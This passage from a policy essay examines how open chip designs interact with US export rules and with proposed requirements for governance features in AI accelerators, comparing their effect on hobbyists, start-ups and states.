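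In their proposal, openness also matters after the sale. The owner could compile each firmware update from public code and review anything the chip was about to send out, and the chip could work without a network connection. One option would let owners always return to a permanent minimum rule, such as a cap on the number of connected chips, so that regulators couldn't keep tightening the limits through updates. In 2024, people were building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts, with fully open hardware and software, for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

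Redmond argues that public review makes the RISC-V standard more secure, and many people who build open chips hope it will also protect against hidden functions in processors.

An inspector who has read every line of a chip's RTL still doesn't know whether the factory made the chip from that code, because someone could add a circuit during layout or manufacture. Petrie and colleagues accept this and say that all sides would need to monitor the supply chain for the secure processors and enclosures, perhaps with random inspections, but they leave the details for later.

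Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. VSpector found 42 previously unknown bugs in CVA6 and XiangShan, two cores that researchers had studied for years. These bugs were honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

The argument for open flexHEGs and the worry about open chip designs mostly concern different circuits. FlexHEGs need an open secure processor, but the accelerator beside it could stay closed. OpenTitan shows that an open chip of roughly this kind can reach production. Nothing comparable exists yet for the tamper-proof enclosure.

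### How US export rules treat a published design

The Export Administration Regulations govern most American exports of commercial technology. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal rules, unclassified technology or software falls outside these regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explicitly applies this to files that describe hardware. The foundation has an interest in this reading because it hosts many open projects, but Warner concedes in his letter that the Bureau has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its rules.

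So anyone may publish Rocket or Gemmini, and anyone in China may download it. The rules that limit how Americans may help advanced chip factories in China also exclude published information, according to eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, but the section's bans on supporting weapons programmes and military intelligence have no such exemption.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication, and so do gun-making files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. The gun exception is a precedent for controlling a design after someone posts it. The closest chip equivalent is the layout, but most layouts are not public. Nobody can print an advanced chip at home, and a rule is much easier to apply at the factory that receives the layout than to a published file.

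Only the public version of a design is exempt from export rules. If a company improves an open accelerator and keeps its changes secret, as permissive licences allow, it has to work out whether it may export the result. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives this warning about encryption and adds that it applies to other exported software. Publishing the RTL also does not exempt the chip itself. British rules likewise exempt technology in the public domain but not physical goods, according to HEECA's guidance for universities, *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022).

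Warner's deemed-export idea would therefore have little effect on finished designs. It could matter more for unpublished work that engineers from different companies share during development. The 2024 exemption for standards covers part of that exchange, but only for low-level technology and some encryption. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes a security technology for processors, reminds members in *Export Controls and CHERI Technology* that belonging to a standards body doesn't by itself exempt them from export law.

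RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020, partly to avoid geopolitics. As Feldgoise explains, the Bureau can't stop a Swiss body from publishing its standard or admitting Chinese companies. Its only clear option is to restrict what American firms do in the association. That would affect a lot of firms, since many of the association's more than 4,000 members are American, according to CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*.

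Basing the RISC-V association in Switzerland protects the standard but little else. The Rocket and BOOM cores came from Berkeley and remain free to export because of the US rule on published technology, which Washington could rewrite. The Linux Foundation says such a change would be "a major shift in existing policy" and knows of no plan for it. The association's location makes no difference to US controls on chips. The United States has more control over a factory in Taiwan than over the association, because it claims authority over certain foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology or tools, and the Bureau says that all production of advanced chips requires these.

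### Who could carry a duty

Rules on chips are hardest to apply to people who publish open designs. Andrew Huang, an American electronics maker, argued against restrictions in *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, published by bunnie studios. He compared a standard to a published book, which nobody can keep from a country's enemies, and he considered limits on sharing it an attack on free expression. The courts might partly agree. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it did not rule out all regulation of such code.

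The lightest duty on authors, notifying the government, already exists for encryption, and the Linux Foundation emails such notices for many of its projects. A similar notice for accelerator designs would take authors little effort. Requiring authors to include a governance feature would achieve less than it seems, because the licence lets the next builder remove the feature before the chip is made.

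Chip makers are the most natural target for rules, and the law already targets them. Under the January 2025 rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip (roughly, one made in a 16-nanometre process or finer) is a restricted AI chip. They can set the presumption aside if the Bureau has approved the designer, if the designer meets certain criteria, or if a trusted company confirms that the chip is too small to be restricted. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that a loophole in this rule was still open. On 19 November the Bureau narrowed the options for unapproved designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

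The Bureau's reasons for the 2025 rule suggest that factories would struggle to check design files for governance features. It found that judging a chip's performance from a design file is difficult and that contracts can forbid a factory from trying. It therefore based the rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which companies can verify. It is harder to tell from a layout whether a location check works than how fast the chip is. A factory or packaging company would probably have to test finished chips, for example by having each one produce a signed statement about itself.

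The versions of the Chip Security Act before Congress apply when someone exports a chip, so the duty would fall on sellers. This approach suits Nvidia's products well, but it would not affect a chip that a builder makes and uses in the same country.

Data centre operators received a new licensing duty in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for controlled chips in data centres that supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 330 B200s. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, and even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

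Operators' duties could one day extend to governance features, for instance by requiring large data centres to install only chips that have them. Such a requirement would apply to chips built from an open design as easily as to Nvidia's, and large data centres are hard to hide. As of December 2026, though, none of the duties on makers or operators requires a feature inside the chip. They restrict who may receive or use chips.

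### Three builders and two kinds of rule

Two hypothetical rules would each require a governance feature. One covers AI accelerators for data centres, as most current proposals do. The other covers every new computing device, which goes far beyond anything in the Chip Security Act. The table shows what an open design adds to what each builder already had.

| Builder | Rule for AI accelerators | Rule for all computing devices |
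|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Nothing that the rule would cover | A slow processor without the feature |
| Funded start-up | A small saving, and a root of trust to build on | A larger saving, and the same root of trust |
| State | Very little | A processor free of foreign licences |

A hobbyist can already buy a gaming computer or rent time on a data-centre GPU. An open design also gives them a processor they can study and change on an FPGA, or have made on an old manufacturing process for about $10,000. At best, it might run a language model with a billion parameters at reading speed. Hobbyists' access to open designs doesn't weaken a rule for data-centre accelerators, because a hobbyist can't obtain the manufacturing process, HBM or fast links that a chip of that class needs.

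The rule for all devices, however, would cover the hobbyist's chip, and a published core such as Rocket has no governance feature. Even so, that chip would be much slower than the billions of ordinary computers already in use, which also lack the feature. For years, those computers would be a far bigger gap in the rule than the open cores. The hobbyist would also still need a factory, and factories could refuse designs that didn't comply.

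Such a rule would be hardest on people who pose no danger. Students who tape out a small chip in one semester would have to add a root of trust, install secret keys in a secure facility and perhaps pay for certification. Huang's business, which uses an open core developed in Europe, would have to do the same for each new chip.

A funded start-up could license a core and hire designers even if no open designs existed. By the earlier estimate, a free core saves it about 3.5% of the cost of a leading AI chip, which hardly changes who can afford to build one. The start-up still needs a factory, a memory maker and an interface supplier to work with it, and the factory must presume the chip is restricted until the start-up overcomes that presumption. It also needs customers, and a data-centre company that must follow the rule won't buy a chip that breaks it, whether or not the chip's RTL is open.

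Open designs may make the start-up more likely to comply. It can build on OpenTitan or Caliptra instead of writing its own root of trust, which is hard for a small team to do well. This would help most under the rule for all devices, where the start-up might be selling a cheap chip made on an old process. A free core could save 29% of the cost of such a chip, but adding a governance feature would use up part of the saving.

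States with a chip industry already have engineers, money and their own closed designs. China's include RISC-V cores faster than XiangShan. Open AI accelerator designs are so far behind that they add little beyond ideas and training for engineers. These states still need an advanced manufacturing process and large supplies of HBM, which publishing more RTL does not provide.

If a state had its own advanced factories, another country's rule about chip features would have no force over the chips that state made and used at home, whether their design was open or secret. A governance feature would bind the state only under an agreement it had accepted. Open hardware would then make compliance easier to verify, because the other parties could inspect the design, provided they could also check that the factories had followed it.

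Open designs help a state most under the rule for all computing devices. Ordinary processors need a large body of shared software, and RISC-V provides that without a licence from Arm or Intel that Washington could block. XiangShan also spares each Chinese company the cost of developing a fast core alone. This situation worried the House committee, and its argument will be much stronger if rules ever extend to ordinary processors. Factories would still limit what a state could build, as they did with SpacemiT's server chip, where an older manufacturing process keeps the Kunminghu core well below its intended clock speed.
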